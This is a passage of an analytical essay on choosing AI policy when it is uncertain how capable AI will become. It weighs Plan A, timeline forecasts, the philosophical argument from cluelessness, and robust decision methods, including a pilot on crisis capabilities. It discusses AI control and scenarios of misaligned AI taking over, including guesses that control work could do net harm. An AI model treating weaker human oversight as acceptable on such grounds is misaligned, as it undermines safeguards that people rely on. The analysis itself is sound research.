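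Plan A also requires companies to publish their research methods. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo says each country should be able to destroy the other's new data centres if the deal collapses. He and his co-authors give something like Plan A a 5 to 20 per cent chance of happening. He puts the risk of total catastrophe at about 15 per cent even if it does. He supports the plan because he thinks people will more likely than not lose control of AI if the present race continues.

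Alexander responds to the possibility of a low ceiling by saying that if AI brings only a few impressive innovations in the 2040s, "none of this really matters one way or the other." Zvi Mowshowitz, who takes the proposal seriously without endorsing it, disagrees in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*. He thinks that people who do not expect superintelligence soon should "absolutely not want to implement Plan A", because they would be giving up a lot to avoid a danger they do not believe in.

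Readers of Astral Codex Ten described the harm that slowing AI might do. One pointed out that if governments had slowed it a decade ago, biologists might not have AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. Others worried that officials would use their control of chips to create artificial scarcity, or that agents hunting for illegal data centres would raid innocent people. A more sympathetic reader thought that slowing AI in a low-ceiling world would mean a few more years of problems that society already tolerates, while failing to slow it in the other world would mean a much higher risk of extinction. That is a reasonable bet if delay is the only harm, but abusive enforcement could also do lasting damage to institutions.

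The Project comes closest to answering the question in its reply to Séb Krier, a critic who works for an AI company. In the discussion below *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, one of the plan's authors writes that its policies only make sense if AI can become far more intelligent than people. The author also concedes that greater government involvement is a downside for anyone who expects it to go badly. In the reply itself, the Project argues that the American government can already commandeer AI companies and block their products, and that publishing research would let the public see how officials use such powers. This addresses the fear of abuse, but it does not explain what governments should do if they set up the system and then find that AI cannot become far more intelligent than people.

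Some parts of Plan A would do little harm in that case. According to 80,000 Hours, the monitoring equipment would add 0.1 to 1 per cent to the cost of a new data centre. A limit at the level of the best human experts would have no effect if AI never reached it. But if AI surpassed experts at reasoning and still changed the world slowly, the limit could delay useful models that were never going to escape human control. The publication rule would also discourage companies from developing new algorithms. The Project counts this as an advantage, but in a low-ceiling world it would mostly be a loss.

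The plan could also backfire in the world it was designed for. *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, a LessWrong essay, notes that the deal pauses software progress from about 2030 while computing power grows a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. If the deal then collapsed, an intelligence explosion would be much faster than without the deal. Making the new data centres easy to destroy is meant to prevent this, so much depends on whether governments would be willing to destroy them during a crisis. A partial version of Plan A might be safer or more dangerous than the full one. Mowshowitz quotes the forecaster Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks verification and transparency alone would achieve a lot.

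### The odds a bettor might use now

Anyone betting on the high-ceiling world needs an estimate of its probability. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published by the AI Futures Project on 10 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow progress. At that point, a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will surpass top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

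Lifland and colleagues' most important evidence came from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems and spent 11 weeks investigating Anthropic. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains that METR combined many test results into one score and found that it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Under other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests, the figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI itself caused about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, but stressed how uncertain this was. The public version of its report omits the detailed evidence for ruling out growth in computing power as the explanation. From METR's figures, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI is making progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be.

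Opponents of expected value can use the same forecasts as an example of false precision. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in August, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, that their timelines had barely changed and that they felt somewhat more confident. Even the most aggressive version of their model gave the acceleration they inferred three months later less than a 4 per cent chance. If specialists with a detailed model can be this surprised, a government that bases a treaty on their numbers may be relying on guesswork.

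A bettor would answer that the August probabilities made the mistake visible. Nobody can score a statement that AI "may" speed up research. The new forecast is also a range 30 points wide, and a rough estimate like this is often enough. In the invented table, for example, restriction is the best choice at both 35 and 65 per cent. The objection is much stronger when the estimate lies near a threshold where the best choice changes, as it would for someone torn between 15 and 30 per cent.

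The Project's range, however, covers only whether AI will surpass experts before 2028, not whether AI could act on that advantage, so it is not a probability for the high-ceiling world. The journalist Timothy B. Lee, whom Mowshowitz quotes, sees a wide gap between people who think superintelligence implies near-omnipotence and people, like himself, who don't. The Plan A author who answered questions about the reply to Krier thinks most such disputes are really about capability. He finds it hard to imagine vast numbers of superintelligent systems, running at a hundred times human speed or more, having only small effects.

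A bettor can estimate separately the probability that AI will far surpass people and the probability that it could then act on its advantage, and then multiply the two. Someone who is certain of the first but puts the second at 15 per cent gives the high-ceiling world a 15 per cent chance. With the payoffs in the invented table, that person should choose open release.

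## The case that no intervention is reliably positive

A bettor needs a probability for each world and a value for each action in that world. Some philosophers think nobody can supply either number once all of an action's consequences count, including those centuries away. If they are right, nobody can say whether any measure does more good than harm, even one that both camps consider harmless, such as mandatory reporting.

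### Complex cluelessness and crucial considerations

Stopping to help someone across a road delays other people by a few seconds. That changes who meets whom and which children they have, and those children affect everyone who comes later. In *Cluelessness* (2016), the philosopher Hilary Greaves argued that our inability to predict such effects gives us no reason to worry. Helping might lead to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, but so might not helping, for exactly parallel reasons. The two possibilities deserve equal probability, so they cancel out when we compare the expected value of helping with that of not helping.

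Greaves takes another kind of ignorance, complex cluelessness, more seriously. It arises when we have some reasons to think that one action's unforeseeable effects would tend to be much better than another's, other reasons to think they would be much worse, and no clear way to weigh these reasons. Her example is a charity that distributes bednets against malaria. Evaluators count the deaths of young children that the nets prevent. But saving children also changes the size of the population, and there are serious arguments both that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad. Unlike the two stories about the dictator, these arguments are not symmetrical, so we can't assume that they cancel out.

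A single new argument can also reverse a judgement. In *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy*, Bostrom (2014) imagines a hiker who is fine-tuning her route when she notices that the magnet in her compass has come loose. Her discovery is a crucial consideration because it puts her whole direction in doubt, not just the details of her route. Several such considerations can form a "deliberation ladder", in which each one reverses the conclusion drawn from the last.

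Bostrom's main example is whether to fund nanotechnology. It could lead to better medicine and clean energy, so we should fund it. It could also produce new weapons of mass destruction, so we shouldn't. But if responsible people hold back, irresponsible ones will develop it, so we should. Responsible people are already ahead, though, and more funding would leave less time to prepare, so we shouldn't. But nobody will prepare seriously until a large project is under way, and a project that starts sooner will take longer, leaving more time for serious preparation, so we should start one immediately. Bostrom adds several more steps and sees no reason to think that the argument ends there.

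He applies the same reasoning to a secretary who sets up a mailing list for Oxford's computer science department. The list's largest effect might be to speed up AI very slightly, in which case setting it up may have made the world worse in expectation.

Despite his scepticism, Bostrom tentatively judges that faster progress on controlling AI would be good and that faster progress in computer hardware would be bad. He also explains that deliberation ladders are less common in private life because billions of people have tried to live well and have learned from the results, whereas nobody has experience of steering a civilisation for billions of years.

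### Possibilities nobody has thought of

Anthony DiGiovanni, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, took the argument further in 2025. He bases it on unawareness, meaning that some possible outcomes have not occurred to anyone and people have thought of others only in terms too coarse to evaluate. For example, "misaligned AI takes over" covers futures of very different value.

*Cluelessness* (DiGiovanni, 2026), a summary that shares its title with Greaves's paper, presents the argument in three premises. First, to prefer one action to another for the good of everyone, we need some reason to expect that we would still prefer it if we could add up all the consequences. Second, we have no such reason if our understanding of those consequences is coarse enough. Third, our understanding of consequences across the whole cosmos is that coarse. It follows that nobody is justified in preferring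 any action to any other on these grounds.

This directly challenges tests over known scenarios. Such tests can show that a policy turns from helpful to harmful only in scenarios someone has thought of, so a policy that appears to be no-regret may do harm in a scenario missing from the list.

DiGiovanni rejects the obvious response that unknown effects are as likely to be good as bad, and so cancel out, because discovering one effect gives us evidence about those we have yet to discover. If a campaigner for the welfare of digital minds realises that public sympathy for AI could make it easier for a misaligned system to take over, she should probably worry more about what else she has missed, but she can't say how much more. The ideas she comes across are also a biased sample.

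History gives this worry some support. People who warned about the dangers of advanced AI may have encouraged others to found the companies that now build it. Greaves and Will MacAskill, who are much more optimistic than DiGiovanni, accept that a medieval altruist concerned with the distant future might have tried to spread Christianity by force and never have considered promoting science. These cases show that large reversals are possible, but not how common they are, because nobody has compiled a matching list of well-meant actions that still look good.

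### Sets of probabilities

People who favour expected value would make a best guess about the unknown effects and act on it. DiGiovanni objects that any precise number would be arbitrary. The usual alternative is imprecise probabilities, which represent someone's beliefs by the set of all probability functions that the evidence leaves open, instead of by a single function. By the rule DiGiovanni favours, one action is better than another only if it has a higher expected value under every function in the set.

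In the invented payoff table, suppose someone can say only that the probability of the high-ceiling world is between 10 and 50 per cent.

| Action (invented values) | Expected value at 10% | Expected value at 50% | Compared with inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restriction | −8 | 40 | Incomparable |
| Open release | 21 | −15 | Incomparable |
| Reporting | 11 | 15 | Better |

Restriction and reporting are also incomparable, because reporting does better at 10 per cent and restriction at 50. But reporting beats inaction throughout the range, so imprecise probabilities alone do not rule out no-regret policies.

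Unawareness changes that. Suppose we add a scenario for everything nobody has thought of, give it a probability of 10 per cent, and let reporting be worth anything from −200 to +200 in it. Reporting's expected value now runs from about −10 to about 34, so we can no longer say it is better than inaction. With limits of −50 and +50, reporting would still be better than inaction. The sceptic argues that we have no evidence about which limits to use.

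Incomparable actions are not equally good. If they were, a small improvement to either would make it the better one. If reporting became 5 units better in every scenario, its expected value would range from about −5 to about 39, so we still couldn't say it is better than inaction.

People must act even when their options are incomparable, and Greaves compares rules for what they may do. A liberal rule permits any action unless another beats it under every function. In the table, it permits everything except inaction. A restrictive rule permits an action only if no other beats it under any function, so here it permits nothing. Under a third rule, it is indeterminate whether restriction, open release and reporting are permissible. Greaves thinks the third rule best captures the discomfort people feel about such choices. She also allows that the right answer may be much simpler, and that a rational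 person may just settle on a probability.

### Wrong targets and missed targets

In *Outcome robustness and implementation robustness* (November 2025), DiGiovanni separates two ways an intervention can fail, using a framework he credits to Anni Leskelä. An intervention has outcome robustness if moving its target variable in the chosen direction would do good overall. It has implementation robustness if it does move the variable in that direction, without side effects that outweigh the benefit.

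Suppose the target is to stop a misaligned AI from taking over, so that people colonise space instead. DiGiovanni doubts that this is outcome-robust. He thinks it is unclear whether colonisation by people would be better than colonisation by a misaligned AI, because each category covers too many different futures. Work towards this target could also lack implementation robustness. Safety research might make AI companies complacent and so increase the risk it was meant to reduce. Or it might reduce that risk but increase another, such as a great-power war fought with new weapons of mass destruction.

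He has worked through the example of AI control, which means preventing an AI system from causing harm even if it is trying to. He divides the long-term future into four categories, depending on whether it belongs to rogue AI, benevolent people, malevolent people or none of these. He estimates the value of control work by multiplying the change it makes in each category's probability by that category's value, then adding the results. He describes the inputs as wild guesses.

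In one version, control work makes a rogue-AI future 2 percentage points less likely and a benevolent human future 1 point more likely. Nearly all of the other point goes to futures worth nothing. If a rogue-AI future is worth 0.7 and a benevolent human one is worth 2, the work loses 0.014 and gains 0.02. A slightly higher chance of malevolent rule subtracts another 0.0002, leaving a net value of +0.0058. If the benevolent future is worth only 0.2, the gain shrinks to 0.002 and the net value becomes −0.0122. The table shows this reversal and two others that start from different guesses.

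| Main estimate that changes | From | To | Net value before | Net value after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of a benevolent human future | 2.0 | 0.2 | +0.0058 | −0.0122 |
| Change in the chance of a rogue-AI future | −0.5 points | +0.5 points | +0.0005 | −0.0045 |
| Change in the chance of a benevolent human future | +0.2 points | +0.04 points | +0.0010 | −0.0003 |

The reversal in the top row assumes that a future run by rogue AI could be worth more than three times as much as one run by benevolent people, which many readers will reject outright. The middle row is much harder to dismiss, because it only requires control work to increase the danger it was meant to reduce. In the bottom row, the work prevents some takeovers but mostly leads to other bad futures. A regulator should worry about both failures and can look for early signs of them, for instance by checking whether companies that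 adopt control methods cut back on other precautions.

### Replies to the sceptic

Greaves and MacAskill argued in 2021 that no reasonable set of probability functions includes one under which work on AI risk saves as few as 0.001 lives per $100 in expectation. This is a good answer to anyone who is unsure only about the size of the benefit, because work that might save one life or a thousand is worth doing either way. It is less effective against someone whose set includes functions under which the work does net harm. The disagreement is then about which functions are reasonable, and the control example shows that this can depend heavily on guesses about the value of distant futures.

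In August 2026 *Cluelessness Critiques Week* (2026) collected replies to DiGiovanni on the EA Forum, a website for effective altruists, who try to do as much good as they can with their resources. Aldred (2026), in *Results*, reports that the associated competition received 76 essays. The three judges said the essays had not significantly changed their minds, and they withheld a further prize of up to $50,000. DiGiovanni was one of the judges, so the verdict is weak evidence that his argument is sound.

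One of the winners, Magnus Vinding, objected that the strict rule lets a single probability function outweigh all the others. He proposed measuring how strongly the set of functions favours an action. One of his formulas divides the difference between the midpoints of two actions' ranges by the sum of their half-widths. Reporting's range of −10 to 34 has a midpoint of about 12 and a half-width of about 22. Inaction's midpoint and half-width are both zero, so reporting scores a little over 0.5 against it. A judge replied that the boundaries of such sets are too fuzzy to support even a graded verdict. But fuzzy boundaries are also a problem for the strict rule, because its verdict can depend on whether the set includes one extreme function.

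Elliott Thornley argued that the sceptic's own rule justifies some preferences. Suppose we have no idea whether a statement is true, so our set of probability functions includes some that give it a probability below 1 per cent and some that give it one above 99 per cent. We can save 100 lives if the statement is true, save 100 lives if it is false, or save one life for certain. Neither gamble is better than saving one life for certain under every function in the set. But if we toss a fair coin to choose between the gambles, we save 50 lives in expectation under every function, so by the sceptic's rule tossing the coin is better than saving one life.

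The same thing happens in the original payoff table. A government that tossed a coin between restriction and open release would gain 5 on average in the low-ceiling world and 20 in the high-ceiling world. The coin toss therefore beats inaction in both worlds, although neither policy does so on its own.

Thornley concludes that choosing an action is wrong if it is best under no function in the set, and permissible if it is uniquely best under at least one. Aldred quotes a judge who liked the argument but considered this very thin support. Staying at a relatively responsible AI company might be best under one function and terrible under another that favours pushing for a pause in AI development. Thornley makes a strong case that some preferences are justified even if we are clueless. But in the table, restriction, open release and reporting are each uniquely best at some probability between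 10 and 50 per cent, so his rule permits all three and doesn't help a government choose among them.

Others would postpone the choice. Bostrom favours strategic analysis and capacity building for this purpose, and he advises against rushing into irrevocable actions. Such steps have option value, the benefit of keeping choices open until we know more. DiGiovanni replies that they can backfire too. Money saved for later can't pay for urgent work now, and a movement that grows to gain influence may attract attention to the technology it fears.

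That reply shows that the sceptic's argument also applies to building capacity. Keeping options open is still sensible when the missing evidence is likely to arrive before the decision, as it might for the question of whether safety work makes companies complacent. It helps much less with questions that no foreseeable evidence will settle, such as whether alien civilisations would make better use of space than we would.

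A more modest reply is that we can judge an action's effects over the next few decades and should act on those. DiGiovanni accepts that intuition is reliable where people understand the mechanisms involved and have a record of success in similar cases, as with everyday choices such as what to eat. Some philosophers propose "bracketing", or setting aside the effects we are clueless about and deciding based on the rest. Bednets would then be worth buying because they save children now. DiGiovanni says that people who accept this should arguably prioritize near-term causes. He also points out that the verdict can depend on how we group the effects, because the grouping affects which ones we set aside.

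He is less willing to grant that we can foresee the next few decades of AI. If AI packs a century of change into ten years, predicting those ten years could be as hard as predicting the twentieth century was in 1900. The appeal to near-term effects is therefore most convincing in the low-ceiling world, where companies, courts and legislatures would keep working roughly as they do now. In the high-ceiling world, we may not be able to predict even near-term effects. People would therefore need a view on the ceiling before they could know how far to rely on this reply.

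### A stricter standard than a government's

The sceptic judges an action by its total value for every being that can be harmed or helped, over all time. DiGiovanni says explicitly that his conclusion applies only to this standard and others nearly as broad. Rules against dishonesty and virtues such as compassion can still guide people who have no idea how the distant future will turn out. James Aitchison (2026), in *Start with Reasons, Not Global Welfare*, argues that judging actions by global expected welfare makes an already difficult task harder, and would start with the reasons for and against each action.

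Governments mostly work in Aitchison's way. A legislature considering mandatory accident reporting would ask whether officials would hear about accidents sooner, what the rule would cost companies and whether it would respect people's rights. It wouldn't have to show that reporting improves the next billion years. Its answers could be wrong, but it could learn from industries that already report accidents and repeal the law if it failed.

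A narrower standard still leaves some of the difficulty. Greaves points out that decisions about going to war, or raising taxes to pay for schools and hospitals, also involve strong arguments on both sides and no agreed way to weigh them. Most people accept that such decisions are partly arbitrary and make them anyway. She takes this as a reason to doubt that cluelessness is as deep a problem as it seems. DiGiovanni would answer that we understand wars and taxes far better than we understand the fate of the cosmos. That is plausible, but it implies that governments can often know enough to act.

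Some arguments about AI policy do adopt the sceptic's standard, including the case for restriction that counts every future life lost to extinction. Anyone who counts those lives in favour of restriction can't ignore the ways restriction might make those lives worse, including ways nobody has yet thought of. The sceptic's argument is much weaker against support for restriction that is based on protecting people alive today.

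## Whether robustness can be judged without probabilities

Even a government that considers only the next few decades has to choose among policies whose effects depend on the capability ceiling. Supporters of robust methods think it can do so without agreeing on probabilities, but people who maximise expected value suspect that the choice of scenarios implicitly assumes them. Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), philosophers with some sympathy for robust methods, examine this suspicion in *Tough enough?*. They focus on robust satisficing, the rule that Lempert and his colleagues often recommend, and think two parts of it need defending. Counting the scenarios in which a plan succeeds may amount to treating them as equally likely. It is also unclear why planners should look for a plan that is good enough in many scenarios rather than one that is best in many.

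### Counting is a way of weighting

Mogensen and Thorstad accept the usual objection to relying on a best guess, and think it also counts against several rules for imprecise probabilities. Under a rule that maximises the lowest expected value, for example, the choice depends only on the most pessimistic probabilities, even if many others favour a different option. But to say that many do, we need some way to measure how many.

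The operations researcher Martin Starr proposed a rule in the 1960s that RAND's researchers cite as an inspiration for theirs. It gives equal weight to every possible set of probabilities and picks the action that has the highest expected value under the largest share of them. In the invented payoff table, restriction is best across 73 per cent of the possible probabilities of a high-ceiling world, open release across 20 per cent and reporting across 7 per cent, so Starr's rule picks restriction. The statistician Leonard Savage had already identified a difficulty with such weights, which is that probabilities assigned to probabilities can be averaged into a single ordinary probability. Here the average gives a high-ceiling world a probability of 0.5, the kind of precise figure that robust methods were supposed to avoid.

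Mogensen and Thorstad offer a possible reply. Someone whose evidence supports only "between 10 and 50 per cent" need not believe that one exact figure in that range is correct. The range itself may be the right response to poor evidence. If so, the share of the range that favours restriction is not the probability of anything. Mogensen and Thorstad are unsure how many people this will convince, partly because RDM's supporters often call the probabilities "unknown", which suggests that a correct figure exists.

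The reply does not work in the more common case where analysts count futures instead of using probabilities, because exactly one future will happen. The table below shows the consequence. A policy succeeds in a scenario if it does better than inaction, and the rows differ only in how finely the scenarios are divided. For example, the high-ceiling world could be split into three scenarios in which one company, several companies or a government builds the most powerful AI.

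| Scenarios on the list (invented) | Restriction succeeds in | Open release succeeds in | Reporting succeeds in |
|---|---|---|---|
| One low-ceiling, one high-ceiling | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| One low-ceiling, three high-ceiling | 75% | 25% | 100% |
| Three low-ceiling, one high-ceiling | 25% | 75% | 100% |

The preferred choice between restriction and open release reverses from one row to the other, with no new information about AI. A government that followed the second row would be acting as if the high-ceiling world had a 75 per cent probability.

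Reporting succeeds in every scenario, whichever list we use. The claim that a policy helps in every scenario considered therefore needs no probabilities, although the list must leave out nothing important. Splitting a scenario also doesn't affect maximin or minimax regret, because both depend only on extreme values, and repeating an extreme value doesn't change it. Supporters of a policy that fails in some scenarios rely on hidden weights when they defend it by how rarely it fails.

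Even with thousands of simulated futures, a policy's success rate depends on how those futures are distributed, as the licensing example showed. In a similar example from Doss-Gollin, a dike succeeds in 70 per cent of futures if they are spread evenly between zero and two metres of sea-level rise, but in 90 per cent if they are concentrated between 0.3 and 0.7 metres. He calls the claim that robustness avoids probabilities "at best, incomplete".

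In the mid-2000s the US government drew up 15 National Planning Scenarios and used them to work out what emergency services should be able to do. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, point out that 12 of the 15 concerned terrorism, which skewed the resulting list of capabilities. If planners had ranked capabilities by the number of scenarios in which they helped, one that was useful only against terrorism could have scored 80 per cent, while one that was useless against terrorism could have scored at most 20 per cent. The ranking would in effect have treated terrorism as four times as likely as everything else, without any official having to state that probability.

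It is less clear how much this matters in practice. McPhail, Maier and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of Scenario Selection on Robustness*, tested 4,611 pollution policies for an imaginary lake town against 300 sets of scenarios. Some sets covered the possibilities evenly, some clustered around four different futures, and others ran from the worst conditions to the best. Changing the type of set often changed a policy's robustness score by more than 10 per cent, but the policies' ranking mostly stayed much the same, which is encouraging for planners who only need to know which policy is better.

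The result may not carry over to AI. All the sets drew on the same five uncertain factors within the same limits, so the study does not show what happens when planners leave a factor out. McPhail and his co-authors also describe an earlier study of airport planning, in which a fixed plan did better across a narrow range of future demand and an adaptive plan did better across a wide one. Restriction and open release are more like the two airport plans than like thousands of variations on a pollution limit.

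### Why settle for good enough?

Starr's rule looks for the action that is best in the most cases, so a planner can care about robustness and still optimise. Mogensen and Thorstad defend the alternative, robust satisficing, by comparing the choice to an election in which each set of probabilities that the evidence allows is a voter. Starr's rule works like plurality voting, with each voter backing only the action with the highest expected value, while robust satisficing works like approval voting, in which people vote for every candidate they find acceptable.

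Different policies can win under these systems. In the invented table, restriction wins the plurality election with 73 per cent. But if a policy needs an expected value of at least 10 to be acceptable, reporting wins, because it is acceptable across the whole range of probabilities and restriction is acceptable across only 75 per cent of it.

Mogensen and Thorstad prefer approval voting because it resists vote-splitting. In their example, 60 per cent of voters favour a climate policy that combines a tax with a subsidy and 40 per cent favour the tax alone, so the combined policy wins. If someone adds a second combined policy with a larger subsidy, the 60 per cent may divide evenly between the two, and the tax then wins with 40. Restriction could lose in the same way if officials drafted four versions of a licensing rule that split its share evenly. Each version would get about 18 per cent,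 and open release would win with 20. A policy can always be divided into versions, so the verdict should not depend on how many someone lists. Approval voting reduces this dependence because a voter who accepts one version can accept them all.

This defence works only if "good enough" is a fixed standard. RDM analysts usually define it by regret, so, as with minimax regret, adding an option can change the verdict on the existing ones. Lempert, Popper and Bankes chose regret because officials want strategies that will not look foolish in hindsight compared with the available alternatives. Mogensen and Thorstad think protection against vote-splitting matters much more than this. They add that a catastrophe is bad by an absolute standard. A runaway greenhouse effect that made the Earth uninhabitable would be a catastrophe even if nothing could have prevented it. The same seems true of human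 extinction, which is a good reason for people worried about AI to avoid defining success by regret.

Someone still has to choose the fixed standard, and the choice can change which option wins. Raising the standard from 10 to 15 in the example cuts reporting's approval to 50 per cent and restriction's only to 71, so restriction wins. Approval voting is better than plurality voting, but it may not be the best system. Mogensen and Thorstad regard this as the main obstacle to their defence, because some other voting systems need no standard of acceptability. One of them compares the options two at a time. In the table, restriction beats reporting across 73 per cent of the range and open release across 76 per cent. Dividing restriction into several similar versions would not make open release win either. Mogensen and Thorstad's argument therefore gives planners a good reason to abandon Starr's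 rule, but not yet a reason to stop optimising.

### Robust methods as rules of thumb

Thorstad offers a different defence in *General-purpose institutional decisionmaking heuristics*. He accepts, at least for the sake of argument, that the right action is the one with the highest expected value, but it doesn't follow that people should choose by calculating it. A parent who worked out the expected value of every kindness would probably be a worse parent than one who acted from love. Similarly, an institution might make better decisions by stress-testing its plans than by attaching a probability to everything.

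He gives three reasons to expect this when uncertainty is deep. A probabilistic model good enough to match the robust methods would be extremely expensive. Reputable consultants often refuse to build one because they don't think they could make it reliable. And a complicated model fitted to scarce data may predict worse than a simple one, since it fits the noise in the data as well as the patterns.

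Thorstad calls the methods heuristics, meaning procedures that ignore some information in order to reach a decent decision with reasonable effort. Shoppers use a simple heuristic when they take the first apple that is ripe, unblemished and cheap enough. Institutions can use more elaborate ones. They have staff and computers, they decide in groups whose members may not share values or forecasts, and their decisions are often important enough to justify months of work. Robust methods suit all these conditions. Treating the methods as heuristics also answers the complaint, familiar from Sniedovich's attack on info-gap theory, that they only repackage old decision rules. Even if the final rule is old, the methods include guidance on how to build a model, look for new options and decide when to stop.

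If robust methods are heuristics, the hidden weights are less of a problem. Treating scenarios as equally likely would be one more simplification, acceptable if it usually leads to good decisions. Whether the methods do lead to good decisions is then an empirical question, and there is little evidence. In their joint paper, Mogensen and Thorstad note that existing studies of RDM examine how people use and perceive it today, because nobody has yet been able to observe the long-run results of the decisions. Water agencies face similar problems repeatedly, so they will eventually build up a record of results. Governments choosing how to handle very powerful AI have no such record and may not get a second attempt to learn from.

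### Does the choice of rule change the answer?

Planners could worry less about which measure of robustness is correct if every measure ranked the same plan first. *Robustness Metrics* (McPhail, Maier and colleagues, 2018) compared measures in three cases: 72 plans for supplying water to southern Adelaide in Australia, 19 ways of operating Lake Como in Italy, and 11 flood-protection plans for the Waas, an imaginary river based on part of the Rhine delta. The table gives the percentage of pairs of plans that two measures ranked in the same order.

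| Measures compared | Adelaide, water supply | Como, flooding | Como, irrigation | Waas, flood damage | Waas, casualties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst outcome and largest regret | 46% | 98% | 90% | 98% | 89% |
| Worst outcome and average outcome | 41% | 95% | 90% | 98% | 100% |
| Worst outcome and best outcome | 49% | 49% | 68% | 95% | 82% |

In Adelaide, the two cautious measures, maximin and minimax regret, agreed slightly less often than two measures that ordered plans at random, which would agree about half the time. On the Waas they almost always agreed. McPhail and colleagues attribute disagreement to plans that change rank from one scenario to another, the same cause Doss-Gollin identified in his dike example.

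Other studies disagree about how much the choice of robustness measure matters. According to McPhail and his colleagues, Jonathan Herman and others compared four measures for water planning in 2015 and found that the choice could significantly affect which plan came out best, although the two measures based on regret tended to agree. Giuliani and Castelletti (2016), in *Is robustness really robust?*, found that the performance of Lake Como's water system varied considerably with the measure its operator used. They recommend treating the definition of robustness as another uncertain factor. Kwakkel, Eker and Pruyt (2016), in *How robust is a robust policy?*, applied five measures to European energy policy, found that each emphasised something different and advised analysts to use several. By contrast, Lempert and Collins reported in 2007 that expected value, precaution and a regret-based version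 of RDM gave similar results.

A "robust" AI policy may therefore not be robust by every reasonable metric. The dispute over access to powerful models looks more like the Adelaide case than the Waas case, because the ranking of restriction and open release reverses when the ceiling changes. Metrics are more likely to agree on interventions that are useful in most crises and differ mainly in how useful they are.

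### A pilot on government readiness for AI crises

Mengesha and colleagues looked for that kind of agreement in August 2026, in a programme run by Arcadia Impact. They asked what a government would need to be able to do in an AI crisis, instead of which crisis was most likely. They cite Britain's experience with pandemics as a reason for this approach. Influenza headed the national risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the planners who prepared for it did not anticipate a virus that people could spread without symptoms.

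The team chose four classes of threat: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological attacks that use AI, and cyberattacks that use AI. For each class they selected three yes-or-no distinctions and looked for a scenario to fit each of the eight combinations. For loss of control, the distinctions were whether access to the AI is concentrated, whether the harm is tangible, and whether AI has begun to improve itself. For cyberattacks, they were whether anyone intends the outcome, whether access is concentrated, and whether the AI acts without human approval. If several scenarios fitted a combination, the team chose the most severe. Readers can see the choices behind the list and propose others, although the list is still not neutral.

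They then listed 65 capabilities, each pairing an action with a target, such as containing a deployed AI system. To rate a capability in a scenario, they answered three yes-or-no questions: whether the scenario creates a need for it, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether the response would fail without it. They also scored its effectiveness as negligible, partial or major, and its side effects as low, significant or severe. Raters had to state their reasons before giving a score. They used the ratings to rank the capabilities under five decision rules, each of which counted the scenarios in which a capability passed a test.

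| Rule | A capability passes in a scenario if |
|---|---|
| No-regret | the scenario calls for it, its effect is at least partial and its side effects are not severe |
| Decisive only | its effect is major and its side effects are not severe |
| Do no harm | its effect is at least partial and its side effects are low |
| Load-bearing | its effect is at least partial and nothing can replace it |
| Worst case | it meets the load-bearing test and the scenario threatens human existence |

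Most of the rules gave nearly the same order. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries came at or near the top under almost all of them. The exception was the rule that counts only decisive measures, under which mobilising institutions passed in just 4 per cent of scenarios and containing deployed systems moved to the top with 32 per cent. Containment was useful in fewer crises than coordination but more often changed the outcome, which coordination seldom did. Mengesha and colleagues suggest that if a full study confirms the general agreement among the rules, governments could start on the leading capabilities before settling how much risk they are willing to accept.

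The pilot is far too small to support that conclusion yet, as the team acknowledges. They rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities, none more than twice, and the people who built the list of scenarios also did the rating. Only seven scenarios counted as existential, so the worst-case ranking is based on very little data. The number of scenarios is also uncertain. The design implies 32, but the team describes a matrix of 28 and uses 29 in another comparison. With 28, the scores of 4 and 32 per cent correspond to about one scenario and nine, so a few changed ratings could narrow the gap considerably.

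Some of the agreement also follows from how the rules are defined. Four of the five accept a partial effect, and the only one that disagreed requires a major effect. Any capability that passes the worst-case test in a scenario must also pass the load-bearing test there. "No-regret" has a looser meaning here than usual, since it allows significant side effects and a capability can rank first without helping in every scenario.

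A larger problem is that all five rules weight every scenario equally. Agreement among them suggests that the choice of rule may not matter much, but it can't show whether the choice of scenarios does. Mengesha and colleagues concede that without explicit weights, the make-up of the list "becomes the implicit weighting". None of their distinctions between scenarios concerns the capability ceiling. When they compared their scenarios with five possible worlds drawn up by the British government, most did not fit the one called "Slow Burn", and the list as a whole fitted "Take-off" better. Someone who expects a low ceiling could reasonably object that the pilot ranks preparations for a high-ceiling future.

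### Testing the weights

A full rating would show whether the order in the pilot is due to chance. Several experts would have to judge 1,820 combinations (65 capabilities in each of 28 scenarios) on five criteria. Mengesha and colleagues tried using language models as raters, but say that researchers would first have to check the models' ratings against those of experts. The experts should include people who expect a low ceiling, because otherwise close agreement might only mean that the raters share a view of AI.

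Governments and researchers should also publish their lists of scenarios, with the reasons for including each one. Critics could then spot an imbalance like the one in the American planning scenarios before it shapes years of spending. Better still, two teams with different expectations about AI could draw up lists separately and rate the same capabilities against both. If a capability ranked highly on both lists, its ranking would depend less on either team's choice of scenarios.

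Finally, analysts should recompute the rankings under several weightings. Mengesha and colleagues object that weights bring back the prediction problem their method is meant to avoid. But analysts can look for the weights at which the ranking changes, as they do in RDM, without choosing a single set. In 2023, Doss-Gollin and the climate researcher Klaus Keller similarly proposed calling a solution robust only if it holds up under several probability distributions.

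Suppose, with invented figures, that a coordination measure passes in 20 of 28 scenarios, a containment measure passes in 9, and both pass in 4. Coordination alone then passes in 16 scenarios, and containment alone in 5. Containment ranks higher only if those 5 scenarios have, on average, more than 3.2 times the weight of the 16. If the ranking stays the same whether the low-ceiling scenarios carry a tenth or nine-tenths of the total weight, people who disagree about the ceiling can still accept it.

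## Which interventions keep their sign under low and high ceilings

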